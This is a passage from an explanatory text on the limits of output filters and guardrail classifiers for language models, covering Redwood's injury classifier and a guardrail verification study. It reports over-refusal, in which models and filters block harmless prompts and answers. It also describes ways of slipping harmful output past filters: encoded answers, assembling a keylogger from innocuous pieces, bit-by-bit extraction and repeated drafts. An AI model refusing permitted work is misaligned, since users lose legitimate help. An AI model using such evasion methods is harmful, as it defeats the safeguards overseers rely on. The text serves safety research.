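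Their second argument does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can encode its answer in any way a user describes, and that an encoded harmful text is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it. For example, shifting each letter three places along the alphabet turns "purple" into "sxusoh". Suppose a filter allows some texts and forbids others. Some code turns a forbidden text into an allowed one, and a filter that sees only the output can't detect whether the user has that code. To be safe, it must forbid the allowed text too. The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, so the filter has to forbid everything or nothing.

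This proves impossibility only under a very demanding standard. A user could agree with the model that "good morning" stands for a poison recipe, but would need the recipe to set up that code. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers would have to use general codes, such as the letter shift. These often produce gibberish, which a filter can block, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users. A filter that also checks the prompt may detect the encoding instructions, and the theorem doesn't cover such filters.

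A developer can return to string rules, and *Position*, a later version of the paper, makes a first attempt at this. But an attacker can also build forbidden material from allowed pieces. A user who wants a program that secretly records typing could ask in separate conversations for an email that invites people to download a file, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Even if the system may return only "yes" or "no", a user could ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time, which would take about 4,000 questions for 500 characters. This attack requires a model that can work out each bit correctly and hasn't learned to refuse such requests, so fine-tuning can still make it harder.

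### How a classifier's errors limit the system

Most filters for meaning are classifiers, which score each text for harm and reject it if the score is above a threshold. If 1% of a model's drafts are harmful and the classifier misses 2% of those, about 2 in 10,000 delivered responses are harmful, even if the system blocks every draft the classifier rejects.

More generally, let *h* be the share of drafts that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful drafts that the filter misses, and *f* the share of harmless drafts that it rejects. The harmful share of delivered responses is then

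$$\frac{hm}{hm+(1-h)(1-f)}$$

Fine-tuning can lower *h*. If it cuts the harmful share of drafts from 1% to 0.1%, and the filter still misses 2% of them, the rate falls from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in 100,000. But the remaining harmful drafts may be subtler, and if the filter misses 20% of them, the system is no safer than before. This could easily happen if the developer also uses the filter's classifier for the fine-tuning reward, because the model then gets no penalty for harmful text that the classifier misses.

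Repeated drafts can make the problem worse. Suppose an attacker's prompt makes every draft harmful, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. The attacker succeeds 2% of the time if the system returns an error after one rejection, but about 87% of the time if it tries up to 100 drafts, because each new draft is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. With an exact string filter, extra attempts can't produce a violation.

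### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to make such a filter very reliable. A model read three sentences of a story and had to write one more without introducing an injury to any person or animal. Injuries included illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. People can easily recognise this class, but no list of words defines it.

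The researchers fine-tuned one language model on fan fiction to write the sentences and another to classify them. The system drew drafts until the classifier accepted one, and gave up after 100. They trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then improved it in three rounds of adversarial training:

1. Contractors wrote examples that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier.
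2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote injury examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

For the final tests, they rejected any draft that scored above about 0.2%, a very strict threshold. They then collected 100,033 new examples without looking for injuries, and people found injuries in 2,447 of them. The table shows how many of those 2,447 each classifier missed and the estimated number of injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences, with 95% intervals.

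| Classifier | Injuries missed | Injuries per 100,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| After handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

About 2.4% of the unfiltered sentences contained an injury, so even the first classifier made injuries roughly 800 times rarer. Adversarial training did not measurably improve on this for ordinary stories. The estimates differ by far less than their margins of error, and those margins are probably too narrow because each estimate is based on only two or three missed injuries.

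Adversarial training did make failures harder to find deliberately. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the first classifier and 44 minutes to fool the last. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes. The failures also seemed milder. One example that fooled the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while one that fooled the last only hinted that a character's father had died. But a single researcher compared the severity, using ten examples per classifier, and team members could still construct examples with direct injuries.

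The contractors could edit both the story and its continuation. A real attacker would usually control only the prompt and would have to get the writing model to produce the sentence, which might take longer. Still, doubling the time an attack takes is a modest gain for a system that must never fail, since a determined attacker can spend far more than 44 minutes.

### Verifying a guardrail classifier

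A developer could try to prove that a classifier catches every text in some harmful region, instead of searching for failures one at a time. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) on three guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a chatbot. They built the classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Each classifier condenses a text into a hidden vector *x* and computes a score between 0 and 1, σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are fixed numbers learned in training. The researchers ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each classifier and drew a many-dimensional box around the resulting vectors. Because σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box comes from the lowest possible value of *w*·*x* + *b*. If *l<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>* are the box's limits in dimension *i*, that value is

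$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\,w_i u_i)+b$$

If σ(*z*<sub>min</sub>) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The single box failed this test for all three classifiers. When the researchers instead drew several smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts, at least one box failed for each classifier.

A failed box doesn't always mean that a harmful text gets past the classifier. Suppose *w* = (2, −1), *b* = 0, and two toxic prompts have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both score about 0.88. The smallest box around them also contains the point (1, 4), which scores about 0.12, but there may be no text with that vector. Kezins and colleagues can't turn such points back into text, so they checked the original prompts and found that each classifier gave some of them scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below its threshold. These were real failures, but ordinary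 testing would also have found them. The largest box contains all 10,000 vectors, so a single misclassified prompt makes it fail.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of each distribution scored above each of two thresholds, one that balanced the two kinds of error and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. For Llama the two thresholds were the same. The last column follows from the accuracy figures they report.

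| Classifier | Threshold | Fitted distribution above threshold | Harmless test texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama | 0.80 | 80% | 3 of 100 |

The 100% for BERT describes the fitted distribution, which evidently leaves out some known toxic prompts that BERT scored below 0.13. It therefore can't mean that BERT catches every toxic prompt.

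The specification covers only toxicity, only the region around the chosen prompts, and only the classifier's last layer. If the earlier layers turn a new toxic prompt into a vector outside the box, a proof about the box doesn't apply to it. For Llama, the box contained the vectors of only 23% of the held-out toxic prompts. A successful proof would therefore have covered a set of vectors, not everything that people consider toxic.

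### The cost of blocking harmless text

A developer can make a filter miss fewer harmful texts by lowering its threshold, but the filter then blocks more harmless ones. Redwood's classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters saw almost no loss of quality in the stories. A story can continue in many ways, so the system could try another draft.

A factual question may have only one right answer. Kim and colleagues used a harm classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, to filter a Llama 2 model's answers to a reading comprehension test. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%, although the test had nothing to do with harm.

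Fine-tuned models also refuse harmless requests, sometimes because of a single word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examines harmless prompts that eight models had refused. Replacing one word with a synonym not associated with harm lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. The models were refusing harmless prompts partly because of their vocabulary, which is the reverse of the error in MemFree. Harmful meanings can also get through when the words are unfamiliar.

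A developer can write an exact test for banned words and enforce it, but for a safety constraint they have to estimate how much harmful text gets through and how much harmless text is blocked, and decide how much of each to accept. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and also limiting what a harmful output can do. For example, the surrounding software can stop a model from sending emails after it has read a web page from an unknown source, whether or not any classifier recognises the page as malicious.
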